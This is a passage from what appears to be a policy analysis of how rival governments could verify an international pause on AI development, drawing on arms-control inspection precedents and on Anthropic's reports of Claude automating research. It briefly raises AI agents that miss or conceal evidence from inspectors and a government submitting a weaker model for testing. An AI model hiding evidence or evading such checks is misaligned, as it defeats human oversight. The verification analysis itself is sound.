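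But that same month, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. In July, it had judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

Both findings can be true. Suppose the 26 percent is a share of working time and Claude does that work instantly. The other 74 percent takes as long as before, so research goes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. If Claude did the 26 percent ten times as fast and another 64 percent one and a half times as fast, research would go only 1.8 times as fast overall. The steps that nobody has sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. According to The Decoder, code review by people has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Code output there has risen eightfold, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

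Under the same law, research could go ten times as fast if AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, and a hundred times as fast if it did 99 percent. A laboratory could automate more work every month with little effect on its speed, then accelerate sharply once AI took over the last human steps.

The 26 percent also depends on how Anthropic measured it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model rated them. Inspectors would want to draw their own sample and use their own raters. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pointed out that the share of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company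 does. If a laboratory's agents run thousands of minor experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, the share rises even if the research isn't progressing any faster.

It also matters which work people still do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. A suspected laboratory might therefore say truthfully that people still set its research direction, but this should not reassure its rival much. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that AI could hugely accelerate progress by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis, even if people still chose the direction.

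Computing power is easier to inspect because it needs chips and electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, describes agreements that set a compute threshold, an amount above which a violation becomes possible, and check all computing power above it. But small clusters can produce important ideas. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so a laboratory has to test them on more chips before using them at the frontier, and inspectors are more likely to notice those larger tests.

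Inspectors could also look at spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking capital's share of research spending, which should rise if chips and software replace salaried researchers. METR suggests tracking algorithmic efficiency, or how much computing a given result requires. These figures would be most useful if both countries had reported them since the start of the pause, because an inspector who first sees them in month 12 has nothing to compare them with.

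### A chemical weapons inspection, from request to report

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the best-developed procedure for checking a suspicion at short notice. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's annex on verification sets most of these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
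| The Executive Council can block the inspection, by 31 of its 41 votes | 12 hours after the request |
| The accused country learns the location | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land |
| It starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they land |
| It gives the inspectors access to the site | 108 hours after they land |
| The inspection ends, unless the accused country agrees to extend it | 84 hours after access |
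| The team submits preliminary findings | 72 hours after it returns |
| The team submits its final report | 30 days after the inspection ends |

If the inspectors land 12 hours after the accused country learns the location, and that country uses every hour it is allowed, the inspection ends after eight and a half days. Preliminary findings could follow around day 12 and the final report around day 39. Both would come within the 52 days available in month 12 under Gan's figures, but a government that waited for the final report would have less than two weeks left to restart its laboratories.

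The 108 hours are a bigger problem for AI than for chemicals. Guards at the gate can stop a lorry full of nerve agent, but a laboratory can delete or move files without anyone leaving the building. Nearly all the evidence in an AI laboratory is also on computers, and the convention lets the accused country log off computers and cover equipment to protect unrelated secrets, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way.

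No country has used this right since the convention took effect in 1997. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that states do not ask for such inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Other plausible reasons are that the accuser may have to expose its sources, that it invites a demand in return, and that a team that finds nothing may seem to clear a guilty country. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody knows whether the deadlines would hold against a government determined to obstruct an inspection.

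### The test-ban treaty's 30 votes

Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an on-site inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. The accused country has 72 hours to explain the suspicious event, and the Council decides within 96 hours of the request. If the Council approves, inspectors arrive within six days of the request and can search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

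On the chemical weapons council, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 members vote to stop it, so abstaining helps the accuser. Abstaining on the test-ban council helps the accused, because 22 abstentions are enough to prevent an inspection. An accused great power could probably find 22 governments that would rather not take sides.

A test-ban inspection is also slow. The team can stay for 60 days, or up to 130 with the Council's approval, because it has to search a wide area for aftershocks and traces of radioactive gas. Those signs can last for weeks, so a long search is worthwhile, but 60 days is longer than the whole response time in month 12 of an AI pause. The procedure has also never been used in a real dispute, because the treaty is not yet in force.

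### MIRI's challenge inspections

Scher and colleagues model their inspections on chemical weapons inspections. The accused country has 24 hours to open a site, and during that time officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectors come from standing lists, and both the accuser and the accused must approve them. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

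These inspections would be best at finding hidden chips. The draft requires every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared and monitored facility, so an inspector who found a larger cluster anywhere else would have proof of a violation without knowing what the cluster was for. Inspectors could probably confirm such a cluster within a day or two of entering a site, but they first need to know which site to inspect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may find it quite difficult to locate clusters of fewer than 100.

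An inspection that finds nothing is much less informative if the inspectors may have gone to the wrong site. Suppose a government puts the chance of a secret programme at 46 percent, and inspectors at the right site would expose it 70 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the government's estimate should fall to 20 percent if it is sure of the site, but only to 36 percent if there is an even chance that a real programme would be there.

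Showing that a system improves itself would take longer than finding its chips. Scher's catalogue of 28 verification methods includes interviews with researchers, AI that screens a laboratory's code for forbidden work, and tests for gains in a model's ability that its declared training cannot explain. Some of the methods are not ready to use. An unexplained gain would be good evidence of secret research, but inspectors could recognise one only if they had already tested the laboratory's models.

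### Inspectors who already work in the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja propose whole-lab inspection, in which inspectors are already inside the laboratory when the report arrives, so nobody has to request access, vote or travel. The inspectors could sort the laboratory's computing jobs by size, check whether the largest jobs were for research on stronger AI, see how long agents worked without people, and question the staff. With this evidence about compute, automation and speed, they could probably say within days whether the report was plausible. As a precedent for permanent inspectors in a dangerous industry, Scher points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

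Inspectors would have an enormous amount to read. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see only about 50 of them. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could direct AI agents to search the records. The inspectors would then need to know that these agents had not missed or concealed anything, especially if the company had supplied them.

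An undeclared laboratory would have no inspectors. Choussat and Khoja propose looking for one by comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips at declared sites, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. These checks should expose a large project but may miss a small one. Even if inspectors found no breakthrough at any known laboratory, they therefore could not rule out a secret one.

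### Monitoring that protects secrets

Harack, Trager and colleagues are less confident that governments can start now. Their Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. For detecting and responding to computing emergencies, its rating is "no" today and "maybe" after the same five years.

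The disagreement is mostly about secrecy. Choussat and Khoja would let a rival's inspectors read a company's code and messages. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover intelligence agencies and armies, which would never allow such access, so they look for ways to check those organisations' computing without revealing it. One of their schemes needs special verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have verified, where software can examine sensitive records in private.

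*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how such a check could work. A data centre records what its chips do, and the verifier reruns some of that work in a facility both sides trust. If the results match, the verifier adds up the chip-hours that remain unexplained and checks whether they would be enough for a violation. Once set up, this system could quickly test a claim about a secret training run, but it would reveal much less about whether a person or an AI had thought of the experiment.

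Scher and Thiergart also discuss how to test the model itself, since a government with something to hide might hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. Secure hardware could confirm that the tested model is the one the laboratory trained or deployed, although current chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Most of the methods they survey need years of development, but they think physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to start with human inspectors and replace some of them with hardware later.

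### Triggers that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network to monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. An unusual pattern would trigger an inspection automatically, so inspections would not depend on anyone's willingness to make an accusation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes similar triggers, including chip use that does not match the declared work, a missed report and a credible tip from a third party.

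With automatic triggers, the worried government in month 12 would not have to reveal its source or make a public accusation, and the accused could not use a friendly vote to stop the inspection. A trigger might also go off before any rumour reached the government. Gan calculates that halving the cost of monitoring would by itself keep cooperation supportable until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9.

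A trigger detects unusual computing rather than self-improvement itself. AI agents doing forbidden research in a declared data centre may look much like agents doing permitted work, and the system would then miss them. It would also raise false alarms. If it watched 200 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, it would cause 24 needless inspections a year. If all the data centres were in one country, that would exceed MIRI's annual limit of 20. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work, though the value of their proposal depends on it.

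### The evaluators that exist now

METR has come closest to testing a claim about self-improving AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model might soon replace an entry-level researcher, and the most reassuring answer available was that the chance was below 50 percent. Five employees initially gave other answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

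The review took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, which is the entire response time in month 12 of Gan's example. METR also had advantages that it would lose in a dispute between governments. Anthropic cooperated and supplied private documents, and METR could draw on its own tests of the model. The model had also been in public use for months without credible reports of automated research, evidence that would not exist for a secret system.

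The review's independence also had limits. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR wants to end such general vetoes. AI companies also give METR access and computing credits, according to its *Featured Research*. METR still criticised Anthropic's evidence, but a rival government could reasonably ask what would have happened if the review had found something alarming.

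Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, so it does not depend on AI companies for its existence. It has tested leading models before release, by agreement with their developers. Such tests can show what a model does, often within weeks, but not who did the research behind it. They also cover only the models that a company hands over. Because Britain is a close American ally, China would hesitate to accept the institute as neutral.

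The American centre, CAISI, has tested Chinese models without permission because their developers had published the weights. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. The report came about 40 days after DeepSeek released the newest model tested. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Even if the tests were sound, Beijing would not accept findings announced this way as a ruling on a Chinese laboratory. CAISI also could not use this method in the month-12 case, because the suspected laboratory has published nothing.

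Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its employees'. This could solve the problems of access and speed, since evaluators who already knew the laboratory could start testing a claim the same day. But they would be there at the company's invitation, so a restraint agreement would need to give them a right to stay and a duty to report to someone other than the company and its government.

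No existing evaluator is a neutral technical body controlled by neither rival. Two countries might manage without one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that in two-party treaties the parties inspect each other 95 percent of the time. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years. A neutral body is more useful when the two governments disagree about a finding, because its conclusion is harder for others to dismiss as political.

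Staffing an inspection body would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A pause would put some of those engineers out of work, which might make recruitment easier, but many would hope to return to the companies they were inspecting.

### When an inspection gives away the breakthrough

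An inspector who can confirm a breakthrough may also learn how to copy it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security, and sometimes no level of access does both. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

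The conflict may be more severe for AI. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but checking a laboratory's code for a forbidden advance means reading the advance. If inspections help the leader's discoveries spread, they could use up much of the response time they are meant to protect. Under the simple version of Gan's catch-up formula, the follower's catch-up time at the start of the pause would fall from 12 months to about 10.7 if inspections made discoveries spread a quarter faster, and to about 8.2 if they doubled the rate.

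Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal these secrets easily. Researchers change jobs and publish their work, companies share breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks. If so, inspections add little to the existing leaks. But this argument weakens as security improves, and better security is one of the most effective ways to give the leader more time. A company that has just spent heavily on security against Chinese spies will also be reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors.

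A government can also become more dangerous simply by learning how close its rival is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s.

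Suppose two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If both know that one leads by 0.6 in capability, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.6, because at any higher level the other team could win by cutting its own precautions. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the chance is 90 percent. Now suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of disaster is about 42 percent.

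The result is a serious warning against publishing every laboratory's progress during a race. It applies less directly to an inspection during a pause, because the teams in the model cannot agree to stop, verify each other's precautions or punish a cheat. The government in month 12 has also already heard an alarming rumour, so it is not choosing between knowledge and ignorance. If the rumour is false, an inspection removes a reason to hurry. In the model, too, a team that learns it is more than one unit ahead can take full precautions without losing the race.

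Inspectors can also limit what they pass on. Scher suggests that an AI could screen the code and report only whether it had found forbidden research, without showing the code to people. Inspectors could also start with records of chip use and open the code only if the records didn't settle the question. Both measures would protect an innocent laboratory fairly well.

Inspections would reassure a worried government less if the report of a rival's breakthrough were true. If inspectors announced that they had found forbidden research, that government would learn that a breakthrough exists, and perhaps that a method its own scientists had abandoned works after all. The inspectors should therefore make sure the project has stopped before they announce the finding, so that the government learns of the breakthrough and the halt at the same time.

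## How arms control treaties absorbed news of cheating

Proof that a rival has cheated does not always end an agreement. The United States kept to a missile defence treaty for years after catching the Soviet Union breaking it. It later left another treaty over a violation that its own defence secretary said gave Russia no significant military advantage. Unlike the false alarms over the Kara Sea and Cuba, these two disputes and three others between 1961 and 2019 involved bad news that was true. They suggest what helps an agreement survive such news.

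### The Soviet return to nuclear testing, 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban in Geneva. The moratorium never became a treaty, so it had no inspectors, notice period or procedure for complaints. American analysts worried about secret tests and had last estimated their likelihood in April 1961 (CIA, 1961). But on 30 August Moscow announced that it would test openly, and it carried out the first of these tests two days later.

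The news was therefore certain but less urgent than it sounded. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) judged that new weapons developed through the tests were very unlikely to affect Soviet military strength within the next few months. The White House (1961) called the announcement mainly "a form of atomic blackmail".

The Geneva conference was the only available forum, and it had no power to police the moratorium. When Washington and London proposed an immediate halt, the Soviet delegate read out Moscow's announcement again in reply. On 5 September, Kennedy ordered the resumption of underground tests in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), but he left an offer to ban all tests that produce fallout open for four more days. The first American test followed on 15 September. American atmospheric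 tests did not begin until late April 1962, partly because Kennedy took until March to decide on them.

The moratorium ended within days, and the Soviet Union had gained by preparing to test while it complied. The U.S. State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) says the decision to test was probably made in late July, but that work on the test sites had been under way for many months. An AI pause that limits only training would also let a country prepare while complying.

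Burr and Montford (2003) blame the collapse on pressure on both sides to test. They say the same pressure shaped the treaty of August 1963, in which the three governments banned all tests except those underground.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to build large early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar in the interior could help guide interceptors, which the treaty restricted. In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*.

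The Krasnoyarsk radar was 30 storeys high, so nobody could dispute that it existed. Soviet officials claimed that it would track spacecraft, but Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that even leading American supporters of arms control rejected this. The radar was built for early warning. Soviet leaders had put it inland to save money, since a legal site in the far north would have had harsh weather and no infrastructure.

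Americans disagreed about how dangerous the radar was. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) warned that such radars take years to build and are a key part of a nationwide missile defence. Krepon points out that an enemy could quickly destroy such a large installation in a war. The radar never became operational.

The treaty had a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials discussed compliance in private. The American representative brought up the Krasnoyarsk radar there, but the two governments had still not settled the matter five years later. Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration had sidelined the commission and that public accusations of cheating made its work harder. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* predicted at the time that Moscow would refuse to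 compromise as long as Washington shouted "Violation!"

Washington kept observing the treaty but refused to conclude any new strategic weapons agreement while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend or end a treaty.

Soviet leaders tried to trade concessions on their Krasnoyarsk radar for American ones. In November 1987 six of them, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, signed *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, now held by the National Security Archive. They complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain, and suggested halting work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped work in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar's equipment if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. The Soviet government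 later made much the same offer in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Shevardnadze also proposed turning the site into an international space centre.

The Americans insisted on unconditional dismantling, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to it. The next month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty and made Washington wary of signing new agreements. Evidence of dismantling appeared only in May 1990, the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left it to build missile defences.

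### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators had removed the inspection provisions from Britain's draft. A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

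Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Other defectors and scientists who stayed in Russia later confirmed that it existed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, warns that these witnesses came from the programme's civilian part and lacked the clearances to know about top-level decisions, which is one reason the programme's purpose remains obscure.

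The Soviet biological weapons program had 40 to 50 facilities and could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Leitenberg found no evidence of a long-range missile that could carry them, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

The convention lets a country complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American and British leaders therefore pressed Moscow directly, as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. In 1992 his successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme under American pressure, and Russia promised to open its military laboratories to visits. Russian negotiators dragged out talks on these visits until the talks ended in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote. Russian officials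 have since gone back to saying that the Soviet Union never had an offensive programme.

The convention survived, probably because the United States and Britain had already given up these weapons and did not want them back, so they had nothing to gain by leaving.

Leitenberg also describes deliberately false news. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, American agencies used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision to cheat. It was still a foolish risk, because a government that spreads rumours of its own secret work gives its rival a reason to start secret work too. An AI agreement could forbid participants to spread such rumours.

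### North Korea's missing plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It then declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) explains how inspectors discovered this was false. Their analysis pointed to several operations, and the nuclear waste that North Korea supplied did not match the plutonium. American satellite images also showed two camouflaged buildings that looked like undeclared waste stores.

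The inspectors could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The CIA's director thought North Korea might have enough for at least one bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The bigger worry was a reactor due for completion in 1995, which could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

The IAEA's governing board took only four days to back a demand for a special inspection of the two buildings. (Fischer says the board gave North Korea three months to comply, but the Christian Science Monitor's *North Korea Raises Stakes in Nuclear-Inspection Game* reported at the time that the deadline was one month, which fits better with the board's finding of a breach on 1 April.) On 12 March 1993 North Korea responded with notice that it would leave the NPT. The UN Security Council merely invited it to comply.

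On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was to take effect, American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend it and accept routine inspections of the sites it had declared. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (1993) warned that North Korea might only be buying time. This warning proved partly right in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how the fuel had been used.

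The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994, after a summer in which both talked of war. North Korea froze its known plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, and the United States arranged fuel oil and two modern reactors costing about $4 billion. Inspectors had to wait at least five years to see the two buildings. In Fischer's view, Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but not further production.

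The freeze held until late 2002. The United States then said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries. North Korea ended the freeze and expelled the inspectors. According to the IAEA, the inspectors had never been able to verify North Korea's original declaration.

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, although the treaty required 90 days' notice (PBS NewsHour, *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty*, 2003). North Korea argued that only one day remained on the notice it had given in 1993 and then suspended. An AI agreement should state that a suspended notice lapses, so that a government that later decides to withdraw must give the full notice again.

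### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that American officials noticed suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014, without naming the missile or giving evidence.

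Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, finally explained the violation in November 2018. Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It had also tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon.

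Russia at first denied that the 9M729 missile existed, and later said that its range was less than 480 kilometres. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so nobody could check these claims on site. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general called a violation "the most plausible assessment", and America's allies did not fully endorse its finding that Russia had broken the treaty until December.

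Defence Secretary Jim Mattis told the Senate in 2017 that the violation did not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although he feared it could undermine other agreements. Washington called meetings of the treaty's Special Verification Commission in 2016 and 2017, the first since 2000. Voice of America counts more than 30 other times Washington raised the violation with Russia, but Russia did not admit to it at the meetings or on any of these other occasions.

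In December 2017 the Trump administration added economic penalties against Russia and began missile research that the INF Treaty permitted. It promised to stop both if Russia complied with the treaty. Ten months later Trump announced that the United States would withdraw.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, because looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly. They demanded that Russia destroy it, which Russia could not do without admitting that it had lied for years. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

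Trump had also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit, as a reason to leave. A day after the exit, his new defence secretary said he wanted to place intermediate-range missiles in Asia, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Russia had complained since the mid-2000s that its neighbours could have weapons the treaty barred it from having. Krepon speculates that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded. If so, neither government lost much it valued when the treaty ended.

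### Which features went with survival

| Case | Immediate military gain | Forum | Time to respond | Remedy that the violator accepted | Other reasons to leave | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tests, 1961 | Small | None for compliance | Months, of which Kennedy used days | None | Both militaries wanted tests | Moratorium ended |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Small while unfinished | Met, but did not settle it | Years | Dismantling | Reagan wanted missile defences | Treaty held and the radar came down |
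| Soviet biological weapons | Potentially large | None that worked | Unclear, as the weapons already existed | Visits, promised but never completed | Almost none | Convention held, but the violation continued |
| North Korea's plutonium | Perhaps one bomb, with more to come | IAEA, then direct talks | Months | A freeze, in return for reactors and oil | North Korea wanted the option of a bomb | Membership lasted until 2003 |
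| 9M729 missile | Small, according to Mattis | Met, but did not settle it | Years | None | China's missiles | Treaty ended |

The military value of a violation does not explain whether the treaty survived. The biological programme was potentially the deadliest violation, yet the convention survived it, while the INF Treaty ended over a missile that made little military difference. In a White House statement quoted in NTD's *US Formally Withdraws From Missile Treaty With Russia*, Trump complained that the United States could not be the only country bound. A government may find being the only one bound intolerable even if the violation barely threatens it.

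The treaties' forums did less than their designers hoped. Neither superpower commission settled its dispute, and the Krasnoyarsk case ended through letters and talks between leaders and foreign ministers. But exposure may have delayed Russia's deployment of the 9M729 missile. Rose Gottemoeller, an American under secretary of state, told Congress in December 2015 that Russia had held off deploying it because doing so would confirm the violation to the world. Russia deployed it about a year later.

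The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile are the most useful cases to compare. In both, Moscow lied about a weapons system for years, Washington demanded its destruction, and the dispute lasted about six years. But Gorbachev wanted a treaty reducing strategic weapons, and the Americans could withhold it until the radar came down. In 2019 Washington had nothing comparable to offer or withhold, and it had its own reasons to want the banned missiles. In North Korea's case, too, the remedy depended on something the violator wanted.

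The accuser also has to be able to check the remedy. It could use satellites to confirm that workers were taking down a radar. Checking Yeltsin's promise to end the biological programme required access to laboratories, and the generals who ran them never granted it.

### What five cases can and cannot support

Five cases are too few to separate five explanations. If each feature in the table is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the cases cover at most five of them. These disputes are also famous because they went badly or dragged on. A fairer sample would include disputes that officials settled quietly and cheating that nobody discovered.

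The type of agreement may matter more than any feature in the table. The moratorium and the INF Treaty depended on mutual restraint among a few rivals, and both ended. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention have so many members that one country's cheating gives the others little reason to leave. A two-country AI pause would be closer to the INF Treaty, although the ABM Treaty, also between two countries, survived the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk.

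An agreement's survival is also a poor measure of its success. The Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force while the Soviet Union violated it for some 17 years, and the NPT still exists although North Korea has nuclear weapons. The nuclear testing moratorium collapsed, but a treaty with lasting limits followed within two years.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) studies five international security agreements, including a case of non-compliance under each, and concludes that an AI agreement will probably need effective verification. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this conclusion. But verification was not enough in North Korea, where inspectors caught a false declaration within a year and governments then had no good way to enforce compliance.

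### How far the cases apply to AI

The greatest difference is speed. Shevardnadze's admission came more than six years after the United States detected the radar, while Gan's model leaves about 52 days in month 12. North Korea suspended its withdrawal 106 days after the IAEA board's demand, and that still did not settle how much plutonium was missing. Kennedy took well under 52 days to respond in 1961, but his response was a decision to resume testing. Governments took years over the radar and the missile partly because they had the time, so they might move faster under a deadline, though none of these cases shows that they can.

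AI violations also vary in how easy they are to see. A large undeclared data centre resembles the Krasnoyarsk radar, since satellites can find it and its owner has to invent a purpose for it. Forbidden research inside a declared laboratory is more like the Soviet biological weapons programme, much of which operated behind a nominally civilian organisation, or the 9M729, which Russia developed through tests that looked legal one at a time. Inspectors would have to combine records from different projects to notice such a pattern. Pasechnik defected almost 18 years after Moscow approved the biological programme's expansion, so the parties to an AI agreement cannot rely only on whistleblowers. A suspect can also spoil evidence quickly, as North Korea did at its reactor, and computer logs are easier to destroy than nuclear fuel.

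Violations that produce knowledge are hard to undo. The Soviet Union could demolish a radar, but it could not unlearn the results of its 1961 tests. Similarly, a laboratory that deletes a forbidden model still has researchers who know how they made it. In Gan's example, six months of cheating lets the follower close most of the gap, and deleting its latest model might reopen very little of it. The remedy would have to offset the gain, for example by taking away some of the violator's computing power.

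States ran all five of the programmes described here, but private companies do most frontier AI research, so the accused government in the month-12 example might not know what one of its laboratories is doing. Governments can also be ignorant of what is happening in state-run programmes. Leitenberg says Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev, and Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed four years to sort out the facts about the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

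Private ownership could make a remedy easier to accept. A government can shut down a company's project and prosecute its managers without admitting that it cheated, an option Moscow did not have with the 9M729 missile. But its rival would have to believe that the company had acted alone, which is harder if the government puts the company's researchers to work elsewhere.

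## Responses short of leaving the agreement

Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration, but governments had not prepared a response. The American strategist Fred Iklé had warned of this problem in January 1961, in the Foreign Affairs article "After Detection—What?" He argued that inspections deter a government from cheating only if it expects to be worse off after being caught. A government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction may cheat even if detection is very likely.

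*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), written for the RAND Corporation, considers four consequences of exposing a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) explains that he thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not keep them up if they endangered policies it cared about more.

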